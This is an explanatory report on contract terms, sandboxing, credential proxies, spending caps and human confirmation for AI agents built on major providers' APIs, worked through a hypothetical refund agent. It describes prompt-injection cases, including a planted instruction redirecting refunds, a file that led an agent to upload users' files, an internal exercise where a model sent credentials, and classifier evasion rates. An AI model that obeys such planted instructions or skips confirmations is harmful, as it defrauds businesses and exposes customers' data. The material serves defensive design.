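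Google Cloud also covers infringement claims over a model's output, unless the customer disregarded or disabled the filters, instructions and other tools that Google supplies for responsible use. Under its terms, an agent's actions "are not Generated Output." If the refund agent writes an email that copies a protected text, the indemnity might cover the text but would not cover sending the email or paying the refund.

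These promises cover only intellectual property, so builders have little reason to isolate an agent just to keep them. The shop would have no indemnity for a mistaken payment even if it had followed every instruction in the guide.

Features still in testing come with less protection. OpenAI provides its beta services "as-is" and excludes them from any indemnity. Google Cloud does the same for previews and limits its liability for them to the lower of $25,000 or the ordinary limit in the customer's agreement, with exceptions such as fraud and injuries caused by negligence. Google Cloud's guide to computer use describes the feature as a preview. Anthropic's computer use is a finished feature on some platforms and a beta on others, so builders have to check its status on the platform they use.

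Builders give indemnities too, and these are much broader. A business that uses Google's APIs must defend and indemnify Google against outsiders' claims that arise from its misuse of the API, its violation of the terms, or any data that it or its users send through the API. The data clause applies even if the business did nothing wrong. OpenAI's older *Business Terms* similarly made customers cover claims related to the applications they built, and held them responsible for all activity under their accounts, including activity by their applications' users. The current *Service terms* refer to a newer Services Agreement instead.

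Liability caps also favor the provider. Google limits its total liability to what the customer paid for the API in the previous six months and excludes lost profits and financial losses as far as the law allows. The cap protects Google and its suppliers but not the customer. OpenAI's older contract capped both sides' liability at twelve months of the customer's payments, but the cap did not apply to indemnities. A customer that had to cover a lawsuit against OpenAI could therefore owe much more than it had ever paid for the service.

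### The refund agent pays a fraudster

If a planted instruction causes the agent to send 200 refunds of $45 to a thief's card, the shop loses $9,000 and still owes money to any real customer whose refund went to the thief. The shop can sue the thief if it finds him.

The shop might also blame the provider, because a better-trained model would have ignored the instruction. If the provider is Google, its terms exclude the financial loss. If a court set aside that exclusion, the cap would limit the claim to six months of payments, or $1,800 if the shop pays $300 a month for the API, and Google could choose to supply the API again instead. The cap in OpenAI's older contract would have allowed $3,600. Neither company's infringement indemnity would help, since nobody has accused the shop of copying anything.

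Google could also have a claim against the shop. If Google's system prompted the shop to confirm some of the refunds and the shop's code approved them automatically, the shop broke the Gemini API terms. But the breach cost Google little or nothing, so Google would have trouble proving damages, and suspending the account would be more practical. If an employee had approved the same refunds by hand, the shop would not have broken the confirmation rule but would still have lost $9,000.

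### The refund agent leaks a shopper's data

If the agent emails one shopper's address and medical complaint to another customer, the shopper's most direct claim is against the shop, which collected her data and chose what the agent could read. Depending on where she lives, she might rely on privacy law, negligence, or promises in the shop's privacy notice.

She will also find a rule in the provider's contract that seems to fit her case. Google requires API customers to make commercially reasonable efforts to protect their users' information from unauthorized access. The shop may have broken this rule if it gave its agent every customer's records for no good reason. A court might consult the provider's guidance to decide which efforts were reasonable, which could make the advice on limiting an agent's access close to a duty.

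But the shopper usually cannot enforce the rule, because only the parties to a contract ordinarily have rights under it. Outsiders whom the parties meant to benefit are an exception. Under California law, which governs most disputes over Google's API terms, the outsider must show, among other things, that benefiting her was a motivating purpose of the contract. Google tries to rule this out by stating in its terms that they create no rights for third parties. The shop owes Google the duty to protect her data, and Google may decide not to enforce it.

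The shopper can still sue the provider without relying on the contract, for example for negligence or under a privacy statute. The liability cap would not bind her because she never agreed to it. She would have difficulty showing that the provider owed her a duty of care and that its model caused the leak, because the shop decided which records the agent could open and ran the code that sent the email.

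Even if the claim succeeded, the provider might not bear the loss. The leaked data passed through the API, so Google could demand that the shop defend the lawsuit and pay the damages, with no cap on the amount. The provider would bear the loss only if this indemnity failed, perhaps because the law forbade it or the shop had no money.

The shop would be in an even worse position if it had built the agent on a Google Cloud preview. An agent that reads customers' emails will almost certainly process personal data, which Google Cloud tells customers they "should not" do with previews. Google Cloud's data protection terms also don't apply to previews unless it states otherwise.

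### Would a court enforce the terms?

Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson doubt that many restrictions on the use of AI models would survive in court. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), they first argue that copyright, which many software licenses rely on, mostly does not protect a model's outputs or its weights (the numbers it learns in training), so a company may have nothing to license.

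The company could rely on contract law instead. But under the doctrine of preemption, US federal copyright law can override state contract claims that would create a private substitute for copyright. Lemley and Henderson also expect limited help from the federal laws against hacking and breaking digital locks. They think bans on building competing models are legally weaker than rules against harmful uses. When they wrote, companies had suspended some accounts, but no model maker had sought damages or a court order to enforce such terms. Lemley and Henderson would rather have legislatures decide which uses of AI to forbid.

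Some of these doubts apply less to the terms for API-built agents. The provider sells a continuing service from its own servers, so it can ask for promises in return whether or not anyone owns copyright in the output. A promise to consult a person before an agent makes a purchase has little to do with copying, so preemption is a weaker objection to Google's confirmation rule than to its ban on developing competing models.

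Remedies are a harder problem because when a builder breaks a safety rule, the victims are usually its own customers or strangers, so the provider has little loss to claim. Public rulings may also be slow to appear because OpenAI's older contract sent most disputes to private arbitration, though either side could still ask a court to stop abuse of the service.

Caps and exclusions can protect a provider even if it is unwilling to sue. If the shop sues over its $9,000, Google can raise them as a defense, and the shop has to persuade a judge to set them aside.

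## Guidance on sandboxes and limited access

The precautions that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google recommend for agents mostly apply an old rule of computer security called least privilege, under which a program gets only the access its task requires. The rule suits agents because it works regardless of why an agent goes wrong. The refund agent can't leak a file it can't open, whether the model makes a mistake or follows an instruction that a stranger planted in an email.

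The core advice has hardly changed over several generations of models. Anthropic's *Computer use (beta)*, written for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, already suggested running the agent on an isolated machine, withholding logins from it and limiting it to a list of permitted sites. Anthropic gives the same advice today in almost the same words. The providers have since added much more detailed instructions, and software that implements part of the advice.

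### Isolated machines and minimal privileges

A container gives the agent its own view of files, running programs and the network, but it shares the host computer's kernel, the core of the operating system. A virtual machine runs its own kernel. gVisor is a middle option, software that handles most of a container's requests before they reach the shared kernel. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* covers Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and the kit for building agents on the same software. It rates the isolation of virtual machines and gVisor as excellent when they are set up correctly, and says the isolation of ordinary containers depends on their setup.

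Anthropic's sample container settings remove the container's administrative powers, make its files read-only apart from some temporary folders, cut it off from outside networks, and limit it to 2 GB of memory and 100 processes. Even a read-only folder of code can contain passwords, so the guide lists ten kinds of files to remove or clean before giving an agent access to it.

In its recipes for computer use, OpenAI tells builders to start the agent's browser with no environment variables, settings that a program inherits from its computer and that often include keys. It also warns that some programming language features look like sandboxes but are not security boundaries. Google accepts a virtual machine, a container or a dedicated browser profile with limited permissions. The profile is the weakest of the three because the browser still runs on the ordinary computer, although its saved logins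 and history are separate.

Isolation matters most for agents that run code or operate a computer. The simplest version of the refund agent only calls functions that the shop wrote, so it has little need for a sandbox. If the shop adds a browser to check parcels on couriers' websites, the browser needs a sandbox. The shop can apply least privilege to its functions by designing them narrowly. For example, the order lookup could return only the orders of the customer whose email the agent is answering, so that a planted instruction can't make the agent fetch another shopper's medical complaint.

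All three providers let builders remove individual actions, such as dragging or zooming, from the list that the model receives. The harness still has to enforce the list. Anthropic tells builders to return an error if Claude calls a tool they have withheld, which implies that Claude might sometimes do so.

Any sandbox can have flaws. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) reports that established isolation software held up while components the company wrote itself failed.

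### Credentials and network traffic

Code that runs inside a sandbox can read any key stored there. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore recommend keeping keys outside, with a proxy, a separate program through which the agent's requests have to pass. For a refund, this would work as follows:

1. The agent's software sends a request to the payment service without a key.
2. The proxy, running outside the sandbox, checks that the destination is on the permitted list.
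3. The proxy adds the key and forwards the request.
4. The payment service's answer returns through the proxy, still without the key.

Keeping keys out of the sandbox prevents a stranger from tricking the agent into emailing them. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* points out that a secure vault doesn't provide this protection if the harness then copies the secret into the sandbox. OpenAI's sandbox software does need one key inside, which the agent's code can read, but that key only permits connecting an environment to the service.

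The proxy protects the key from theft but doesn't prevent misuse of the account. It will add the key to a fraudulent refund request unless the builder programs it to check the amount and the recipient. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a similar check in the web version of Claude Code, where the agent gets a limited credential for saving code to GitHub and a proxy checks details such as the destination branch before attaching the real credential.

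The guides give conflicting advice on passwords. OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents* says to keep credentials out of prompts and the agent's instructions. In October 2026, Anthropic's computer use guide told builders whose agent must log in to put the username and password in the prompt, inside labeled tags. The same guide warned that logins increase the risk of harm from prompt injection and advised against giving the model login information at all. A builder can often avoid the problem by having the harness log in before the model takes over the browser. The model then never receives the password, although it can still do whatever the logged-in account allows.

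An allowlist, or list of permitted sites, limits which sites the agent can visit and send data to. Google calls a blocklist of prohibited sites "a good starting point" and an allowlist more secure. A blocklist has to include every dangerous site, and an attacker can register a new one in minutes. OpenAI tells builders to list the permitted domains and actions and block everything else.

Network isolation and file isolation depend on each other. Anthropic explains that without network isolation, a manipulated agent could send out any secret file it can read, and without file isolation, it could escape the sandbox and regain network access.

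An allowlist limits where data can go, but it doesn't check what the data is or who will receive it. Anthropic learned this from an outside report about Cowork, its desktop agent for office work. Cowork's allowlist included Anthropic's own API because Cowork needs it to run. A malicious file contained instructions and an attacker's API key, and Claude uploaded the user's other files to the attacker's Anthropic account. Anthropic wrote, "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated." It fixed this by rejecting requests that use any key other than the user's. It now treats each allowlist entry as permission to use every function available at that address.

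The shop has the same difficulty with its mail server. The refund agent must use the server to answer customers, but it could also use it to send one customer's data to another.

### Step limits and logs

Google's sample program stops the agent's loop after five rounds, compared with ten in Anthropic's main example and twenty in OpenAI's. Anthropic says its limit guards against endless loops that could cause "unexpected API costs," which are what the builder pays for the model, not what the agent spends. OpenAI's advice to set "step, time, or cost limits" also seems to be about the cost of a run. An agent can pay a refund of any size in one round, so a step limit does little to protect the shop's money.

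OpenAI's sample harness waits 30 seconds for a script to finish, but OpenAI cautions that this limits only how long the harness waits. The script may still be running in the sandbox, so the sandbox needs its own time limit.

Google gives the most specific advice on logs, recommending that the builder's software record prompts, screenshots, the actions the model suggested, the safety system's responses and the actions the software executed. If a shop's customer gets two refunds, such a log could show whether the model requested two refunds or the software executed a single request twice. Anthropic recommends recording traffic at the proxy, where the agent can't reach the records.

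Logs help a builder investigate a loss and perhaps prevent the next one. But Anthropic notes that after a planted instruction works, the log shows only "a successful, authorized API call." The shop would see a $45 refund that looks like all the others, and would notice the theft only by comparing the card that received the refund with the one used for the purchase. Detailed logs also create another copy of customers' emails and complaints, which the shop has to protect.

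### What each provider supplies

In the table, "supplied" means the provider offers working software or a setting, and "recommended" means the builder has to do the work. "Unsaid" means the item isn't mentioned in *Securely deploying AI agents* for Anthropic, or in the computer use guides for OpenAI and Google.

| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated environment | Supplied: container example, open-source sandbox software, hosted sandbox | Supplied: container recipe, hosted sandbox | Supplied: container example, hosted sandbox |
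| Minimal privileges | Recommended, with sample settings | Recommended | Recommended briefly |
| Keys outside the sandbox | Supplied for hosted agents, otherwise recommended | Supplied for hosted sandboxes, otherwise recommended | Supplied for hosted agents; the computer use guide says only to avoid sensitive data |
| Permitted sites | Supplied in its sandbox software | Supplied in hosted sandboxes, otherwise recommended | Supplied for hosted agents, otherwise recommended |
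| Step limit | In sample code | Recommended, and in sample code | In sample code |
| Log of the agent's actions | Recommended, at the proxy | Unsaid | Recommended in detail |
| Cap on money the agent pays out | Unsaid | Unsaid | Unsaid |

With hosted products, the provider does some of the builder's work. In its Managed Agents service, Anthropic runs both the agent and the sandbox, although its computer use tool isn't currently available there. OpenAI lets code in its hosted sandboxes use a placeholder instead of a real key, and a proxy swaps in the real key in requests to approved hosts. Anthropic documents the same kind of substitution for its managed agents.

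Builders who rent a sandbox need to check its network settings. OpenAI allows outbound connections by default. A builder can turn them off or limit them to a list of one to 100 exact host names, with separate entries for subdomains and any address a site redirects to. Google has used opposite defaults for two of its services. Schmid's *Gemini Managed Agents* describes unrestricted outbound access by default for agents hosted through the Gemini API, and Google's *Environments in managed agents* explains that builders can set network rules there. Google Cloud's *Managed Agents API on Agent Platform sandbox environment* describes a sandbox with no external access until the builder lists the permitted domains. The closed default is safer for builders who never read the documentation, because their agent fails visibly and they have to decide which sites it needs.

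### Measured costs and benefits

Claude Code used to ask the user before running most commands. In a sandbox, it can run commands without asking, and it asks only when Claude tries to cross the sandbox's boundary. In October 2025, Anthropic reported that sandboxing had cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use.

This figure measures interruptions, and neither that post nor the May 2026 post that repeats it compares how often agents caused harm with and without a sandbox. Fewer prompts may make people read the remaining ones more carefully, but that benefit doesn't apply to a refund agent that runs unattended, because it has no prompts.

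An internal exercise in February 2026 gives better evidence of why isolation is needed. An Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt into Claude Code. Along with ordinary setup steps, the prompt included an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude complied in 24 of 25 attempts. The model's defenses look for instructions that conflict with what the user wants, but the user had entered these instructions. Anthropic concluded that only restrictions on files and network traffic would have protected the credentials. That is very plausible, since software can't send a file it can't read, but Anthropic doesn't report repeating the attempts with those restrictions in place.

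How much a sandbox slows an agent depends on the agent's work. Anthropic estimates that gVisor barely slows pure computation, makes simple requests to the operating system about half as fast, and slows work that constantly opens and closes files by a factor of 10 to 200. Firecracker, a lightweight type of virtual machine, starts in under 125 milliseconds and needs less than 5 MiB of extra memory. Neither would noticeably slow a refund agent that waits seconds for each model response. A coding agent that opens thousands of small files might become much slower under gVisor.

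Isolation also causes operational problems. Cowork first ran entirely inside a virtual machine, so any failure while the machine was starting made the whole product unusable. Anthropic moved the agent loop outside and kept only code execution inside. Corporate customers then found that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside the machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterward, but admits that this is not the same as live monitoring.

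### When the agent is authorized to do the harmful thing

Suppose the shop follows all of this advice. Its agent runs in a well-configured virtual machine, the payment key stays behind a proxy, and the network allows only the order database, the mail server and the payment service. A stranger could still send an email that misleads the model into treating a new card as the destination for refunds.

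The model calls the refund tool for $45. The destination is on the allowlist, so the proxy adds the key, and the payment service sends the money. The log records a success. The sandbox has worked as designed, because the shop built the agent to pay refunds. The isolation keeps the stranger out of the shop's other systems, but it can't distinguish this refund from a proper one.

To prevent this harm, the builder has to restrict the action itself. In a small example from OpenAI's computer use guide, the model sees a made-up page about a parcel and has to click "Show pickup details" to find the locker number and code. The prompt tells the model to use only screenshots and left clicks, but the sample doesn't rely on the model to obey. The harness permits only screenshots and plain left clicks inside that one control. It also blocks all requests from the page to the internet and stops after six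 requests to the model.

The harness checks the click position twice, the second time immediately before clicking, because the page may have changed since the first check. At the end, it checks on the page whether the details are open instead of relying on the model's answer. The shop could do the same by rechecking the card and the amount just before it pays, and by checking with the payment service whether the refund went through.

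A second sample goes further by checking the content of an action. The model fills in a visitor badge, and the harness lets it type only the name "Mira." A refund cap needs the same few lines of code, checking the amount and the card instead of the name.

Restrictions this tight require the builder to know the task in advance. When the builder can fully specify every allowed action, OpenAI offers a feature called Decisions, in which the model only picks from a list. The shop could offer "refund the purchase price to the original card," "decline" and "send to an employee," so the model couldn't enter the wrong amount or card number. An agent that researches suppliers across the web couldn't work this way, because its builder can't list every action beforehand.

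OpenAI recommends that its GPT-6 Astra model control the browser by writing scripts, which makes such checks harder to write because a single script can perform many actions. In that case, OpenAI says, builders should enforce permissions in the functions the script can call and in the environment where it runs.

Google's sample program is much more permissive. It opens any address the model requests, and the advice to filter addresses appears separately, in a list of best practices near the end of the guide. Builders who copy this sample have to remember to restrict what the agent can do, whereas those who start from OpenAI's parcel sample have to add each new capability deliberately.

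### Capping the refund agent's losses

In this example, the shop's payment account holds $60,000, and on a normal day the agent pays 20 refunds of $45 each, or $900. The agent has an open payment credential, a key that can send any amount to any card.

| Limits enforced by the shop's software | Greatest loss in one day |
|---|---|
| None | $60,000, possibly in a single payment |
| $100 per refund | $60,000, in at least 600 payments |
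| $100 per refund and $1,500 per day | $1,500 |

The cap per refund doesn't reduce the greatest possible loss. It only slows the thief, who could still empty the account in 100 minutes at one refund every ten seconds. The daily cap cuts the maximum loss by 97.5% and leaves room for an ordinary day's refunds. In the earlier example, where a planted instruction caused 200 refunds of $45 to a thief's card, the daily cap would have stopped the agent after 33 refunds and limited the loss to $1,485 instead of $9,000.

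The cap has to be in software that the model cannot change. An instruction such as "never refund more than $1,500 a day" would fail even with a model that follows instructions, because a model answering one email has no record of what the agent has paid in response to the others. A planted instruction might also override it. The agent must have no other route to the payment service. If it can run code and the open key is in its sandbox, it can bypass both the refund tool and the cap.

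The real limit can be higher than $1,500. If the shop runs four copies of the agent and each keeps its own count, the limit is $6,000. If the count resets at midnight, a thief can take $1,500 just before midnight and another $1,500 just after. A rolling 24-hour window prevents this. Two simultaneous requests could also both use the last of the day's allowance unless the software reserves the amount before it pays.

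A daily cap doesn't limit the total loss if nobody notices the theft, so a thief could take $45,000 over 30 days. The shop can make theft much harder by refunding only the card used for the purchase, and only once per order. Refunds then can't go to a stranger's card. The shop may still refund its own customers by mistake or because they lied, but the caps limit those losses too.

Caps also delay some valid refunds. If a batch of kettles arrives cracked and 40 customers each claim $45 on the same day, the agent can pay 33 of them, and the other seven wait until the next day or until an employee approves their refunds.

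## Human review and confirmation steps

Spending caps limit how much the refund agent can lose, but they don't determine whether a particular customer deserves her $45. The providers tell builders to involve a person in judgments like that. They call this "human in the loop," "human review" or "supervision," and the person's job varies a great deal.

### Four kinds of oversight

When an employee approves each action, the agent proposes every refund and waits for an answer before sending the money. An employee who reviews finished decisions reads a whole case, such as an insurance claim with its evidence and the agent's recommendation, and can change the outcome before it takes effect. A person who watches the agent lets it work and intervenes only when something looks wrong, and may have only a few seconds to notice a bad click. An auditor reads the records afterward, too late to stop a payment,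 but can find a pattern that no single payment shows, such as a dozen refunds to one card.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | Suggested for consequential decisions | Expected for purchases, deletions, messages and other listed actions | Required whenever Google's service asks for confirmation |
| Review a finished decision | Required for high-risk recommendations about individuals | "Human review" required for high-stakes actions in sensitive areas | "Human supervision" required for harmful automated decisions in high-risk fields |
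| Watch and stop | Required for dangerous equipment | Shown in a sample program | Recommended for important tasks |
| Audit afterward | Logging recommended | Suggested after OpenAI's monitor ends a conversation | Detailed logging recommended |

Only Anthropic's "qualified person" rule specifies what the reviewer must be able to do. OpenAI's phrase "human review" would fit either of the first two rows. Google advises builders to supervise computer use closely and to avoid it where serious errors can't be corrected. A refund to a thief's card may well be such an error.

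OpenAI uses a monitor on some API conversations with its Astra models. The monitor can end a conversation if the agent may have misread its instructions, for example before deleting data. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* suggests that builders then give someone a way to review what the agent did. An API conversation that ends this way can't resume, so the reviewer can only establish what has already happened.

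### When the agent should ask

OpenAI sorts risky actions into three levels:

- The user must take over for the last step of a password change, or to get past a browser's security warning.
- The agent must ask immediately before it deletes data, changes permissions, sends a message, completes a financial transaction, solves a CAPTCHA or installs newly downloaded software.
- Approval in the user's original request is enough for logging in to a site the user named, uploading a file or moving one.

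Under these rules, the refund agent needs approval for every refund and for every email it sends on the shop's behalf. The rules suit an agent whose user is at the screen, but a shop that followed them exactly would need an employee to send everything the agent drafted.

OpenAI advises that the agent finish all the safe work and ask for confirmation just before the risky step, so that the person sees a specific amount and recipient instead of a vague plan. For sensitive data, the agent has to ask earlier, before typing it into a web form, because OpenAI counts the typing as sending. One confirmation can cover several imminent actions if each is well defined. If the person declines, the harness must tell the model which steps ran and which didn't, or the model may continue as though everything had succeeded.

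Google recommends similar timing in a sample instruction that builders can give the model. An agent sending money should fill in the recipient and the amount, then stop before clicking the final "Send" button. Google describes this instruction as a way to "define and enforce" a builder's safety boundaries, but only software can enforce them, as with the refund cap.

OpenAI is clearer that such instructions complement, rather than replace, the controls in the builder's software. An earlier version of its guide, *Computer use*, which refers to GPT-5.4, gave the same three levels but mostly asked builders to think about confirmation as part of product design. The current version tells them to enforce the rules in the application and the environment where it runs.

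### The confirmation exchange

Google and OpenAI run services that flag risky actions in their computer use tools, and both companies expect a reply to these flags. The shop might, for example, have its agent use Google's tool to click through the payment service's website instead of giving it a refund function.

1. The model proposes a click on "Send refund." Google's safety service checks the proposal and attaches the decision `require_confirmation` and a short explanation.
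2. The harness pauses and shows the explanation to a person.
3. If the person agrees, the harness performs the click. If the person refuses, it doesn't.
4. After the click, the harness sends Google a screenshot of the result, along with a field called `safety_acknowledgement` set to true.

The service can also block an action or allow it without comment. Its seven policy categories cover payments, sensitive records, messages, new accounts, changes to data, consent banners and legal agreements.

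OpenAI's version works in much the same way. Microsoft's *Computer Use (preview) in Azure OpenAI* gives the most detailed description, though it covers an older preview tool. That tool checked for planted instructions in the screenshot, websites unrelated to the task, and sensitive websites. The two website checks needed the page's address, which was optional, so a builder who never sent it got only the check for planted instructions.

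When a check was triggered, the API attached a warning with an ID to the model's next proposed action. The harness had to return that ID in a list of acknowledged checks. Microsoft told builders to refer every such case to the end user. For sensitive sites, it called for a "watch mode," in which the application makes sure someone is following along, perhaps by measuring the user's activity on the page.

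The API required the harness to acknowledge safety checks. In *Computer tool has unacknowledged safety check*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a builder posted the error that the API returned when the harness skipped this step, and asked how to make the model "ignore it and continue." *How to Acknowledge "Confirming action with user"* describes another builder's opposite problem. The model's reasoning summary mentioned confirming an action with the user, but the API sent no safety check, so the harness had nothing to acknowledge and the run stalled. A model can ask for permission without any flag from the service, so a harness needs a way to handle both safety checks and the model's own requests.

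According to Orgo, which supplies virtual computers for agents, OpenAI shut down the preview model on July 23, 2026. The current tool still sends pending safety checks.

Neither company can see whether anyone was asked to confirm. The builder's software writes the acknowledgement, and the provider receives the same value whether an employee spent two minutes comparing card numbers, clicked without reading, or never saw the warning. OpenAI's reference documentation for programmers, *Class ResponseComputerToolCallOutputItem*, defines the field as holding checks "acknowledged by the developer," and the field can establish nothing more. Response time might offer a clue, since code replies in milliseconds and people take seconds, but a builder can also program the software to wait.

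The acknowledgement also arrives late, because it is sent with the screenshot taken after the action. The refund has already gone through when the provider gets its first chance to reject the request, so the provider can't stop the action it flagged and can only withhold the model's next step.

### Settings and sample code that skip the person

Google seems inconsistent about how much the confirmation matters. Google Cloud tells builders they may not bypass it, and its sample program prints a warning in red and repeats its question until someone types yes or no.

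According to its Gemini API page, Google lets builders disable some of the seven policies. The page's example disables the data modification policy so that an agent can archive old log files without interruption. Tech Dev Notes' *Computer use* (2026), an outside log of changes to Google's documentation, records that Google renamed this setting from `safety_policy_overrides` to `disabled_safety_policies` on June 25, 2026. Google also added a note that its service may still request confirmation after a builder disables a policy, so every application must be able to handle such requests.

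Disabling a policy can be reasonable. A person who has to approve archiving every log file will soon stop reading the requests and be less alert when an important one appears.

Google's sample confirmation function for the Gemini API prints the explanation and then always returns "CONTINUE." A comment beside it mentions "TERMINATE" as the alternative, so Google evidently meant the function as a placeholder for the builder to complete. But a builder who deployed it unchanged would approve every flagged action automatically, which Google's terms forbid. The full agent loop on the same page uses earlier code that doesn't check for flags.

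Steel, which rents out cloud browsers, openly makes a similar choice. The starter projects in its *Drive a browser with OpenAI Computer Use* acknowledge every safety check automatically. Steel says this suits a demonstration, but tells builders to turn it off in production and have a person approve each check. In the Python and TypeScript versions, a pending check raises an error when automatic acknowledgment is off, so the builder still has to write the approval screen.

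Other sample programs are more cautious. Orgo's example keeps a person involved in pending checks. OpenAI's sample stops at a pending check, and OpenAI tells builders to add a function for human approval only if their application can handle one. If a builder forgets a step, OpenAI's sample produces an agent that stops too often, while Steel's produces one that never stops.

Approval is harder when GPT-6 Astra controls the browser by writing scripts, because the reviewer has to understand code. OpenAI's sample, which it calls a conservative demonstration, prints each script and runs it only if a person types "yes." A shop employee who knows a lot about refunds may not be able to read the script.

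### How often people catch a dangerous action

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an experiment with permission prompts. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behavior mattered. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

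The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. An automatic classifier, which Anthropic calls auto mode, stopped 937 of the same 1,053, or 89%. The testers caught only six commands that the classifier allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943, or 89.6%.

Testers' attention also seemed to fade. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Some of that difference could reflect who reaches a fiftieth prompt, since people who click quickly get there sooner.

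These testers had little to lose because the code wasn't theirs. A programmer responsible for a live database would probably read more carefully. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was making the classifier the default in Claude Code. Still, an employee who approves refunds all day has a job much like the testers', because the requests look alike and nearly all are fine.

Anthropic's usage figures are weaker evidence of fatigue. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, but that rate is correct if 97% of the commands are safe. By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. They may read plans more closely, or plans may give them more to disagree with, including matters of taste.

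Many users turn off some or all of the prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of users had either used the mode that skips all permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. The shop can prevent this by not giving its employees a way to turn off the prompts, but an employee who approves every prompt gets much the same result.

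There is some evidence that review helps. To test its classifier, Anthropic collected 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in employees' real sessions. Employees refused some of them, and someone flagged the others later, so people working on their own projects did stop some real mistakes. Anthropic doesn't report how many they approved, so their catch rate is unknown. The experiment's higher rate early in a session also suggests that people do better when they see fewer prompts.

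### Using software to choose what people review

Auto mode reduces the number of confirmation prompts. It allows low-risk actions, such as reading files, and sends riskier ones to a two-stage classifier. The first stage is a fast yes-or-no filter that errs toward blocking. If it flags an action, a slower stage reasons through the case. The classifier receives the user's messages and the proposed actions. It doesn't receive Claude's explanations, which could sway it toward a bad decision, or the results of earlier actions, which could contain planted instructions.

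| | Safe actions blocked, of 10,000 | Real dangerous actions missed, of 52 | Staged data thefts missed, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 17% comes from only 52 real cases, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For instance, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" some proposed code changes hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

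Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backward for someone who carefully reviews every action, and that it doesn't replace careful review of high-stakes infrastructure. The later experiment doesn't contradict this, because it measured how people respond to a long series of prompts.

Anthropic's other tests also favor the classifier, with some qualifications. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and a model graded the harm. The classifier missed 12% of the attacks that the safety company Apollo Research designed to get past it, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. In a separate test of planted instructions by Trajectory Labs, no attack succeeded in auto mode, but the classifier had almost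 nothing to prevent because only 0.09% succeeded against the latest Claude models with no checks at all.

After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking a person for approval. If nobody is available, it shuts down. OpenAI also uses an automatic reviewer for approvals when its staff run Codex, its coding agent.

### What review would cost the shop

Suppose the refund agent takes 200 actions a day: 90 order lookups, 90 emails and 20 refunds. Suppose also that 1% of these actions, or two a day, are harmful. The number of harmful actions a reviewer stops is the total number of harmful actions times the share that reaches the reviewer times the chance that the reviewer catches each one.

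The example uses the 13.6% from Anthropic's experiment and one minute per review for an employee who approves out of habit. It assumes 60% and three minutes for a careful employee. It gives the filters the error rates Anthropic measured for coding, though a filter for refunds might do worse.

| Arrangement | Reviews per day | Staff time per day | Harmful actions stopped per day |
|---|---|---|---|
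| Every action, approved out of habit | 200 | 3 hours 20 minutes | 0.27 |
| Every action, reviewed carefully | 200 | 10 hours | 1.20 |
| Actions flagged by the fast filter, reviewed carefully | 19 | 56 minutes | 1.12 |
| Actions flagged by both stages, reviewed carefully | 2 or 3 | 7 minutes | 1.00 |

Carefully reviewing everything prevents the most harm, but it takes more than one employee's working day. The fast filter prevents 93% as much harm in less than a tenth of the time. If staff cost $25 an hour and each harmful action costs $45, the shop would spend $250 a day on careful review of everything to prevent $54 in losses, or about $23 on the fast filter to prevent $50.

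Even if the filter didn't improve the employee's attention, it would still save time. A reviewer who caught only 15% of the flagged harmful actions would stop as many as one who approved all 200 out of habit.

About two-thirds of the actions the two-stage filter flags are harmful. If the shop blocked them all, it would stop 1.66 harmful actions a day and lose about 0.8 valid ones. If the careful employee reviewed them instead, the shop would stop only 1.00 harmful action a day, because the employee approves 40% of the harmful ones. Review therefore only makes sense if wrongly refusing a customer costs the shop nearly as much as a wrong payment. Review is much more useful with the fast filter, since blocking everything that filter flags would stop about 17 valid actions a day.

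These results depend heavily on how common harmful actions are. If only one action in a thousand is harmful, the fast filter still flags about 17 actions a day, but 99% of them are false alarms. The employee is again approving a long series of harmless requests, and the assumed 60% becomes hard to believe.

The shop's software can already compare the card numbers, so the shop can make the review more effective by having the employee focus on questions that software handles badly, such as whether a customer's account of the damage makes sense.

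Audits can cover some of the actions nobody reviewed in advance. If six of a month's 600 refunds were wrong, a random sample of 50 would have a 41% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 200 would have a 91% chance. The auditor would still have to recognize the error. Steel records browser sessions for later review, but advises builders to keep their own logs too. If a thief repeatedly sent refunds to the same card, sorting those logs by receiving card would expose the theft faster than any random sample would.

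## How providers approve, monitor and suspend customers

The builder controls approval screens, audits and refund logs, but the provider decides who can use the model. It can vet customers before giving them access, or admit nearly everyone and look for violations afterward. OpenAI vetted applications in the early years of its API and switched to monitoring in 2022. OpenAI and Anthropic now use prior approval again for certain customers and uses.

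### App review and why it ended

OpenAI's changelog shows that its early rules were detailed. In February 2021 the company clarified that builders could not make tools that write tweets or Instagram posts. It added case-by-case requirements in March, and by November its guidelines listed uses it almost always approved and uses it did not allow. In 2022 it renamed the process "App Review" and sorted applications into categories, each with its own requirements.

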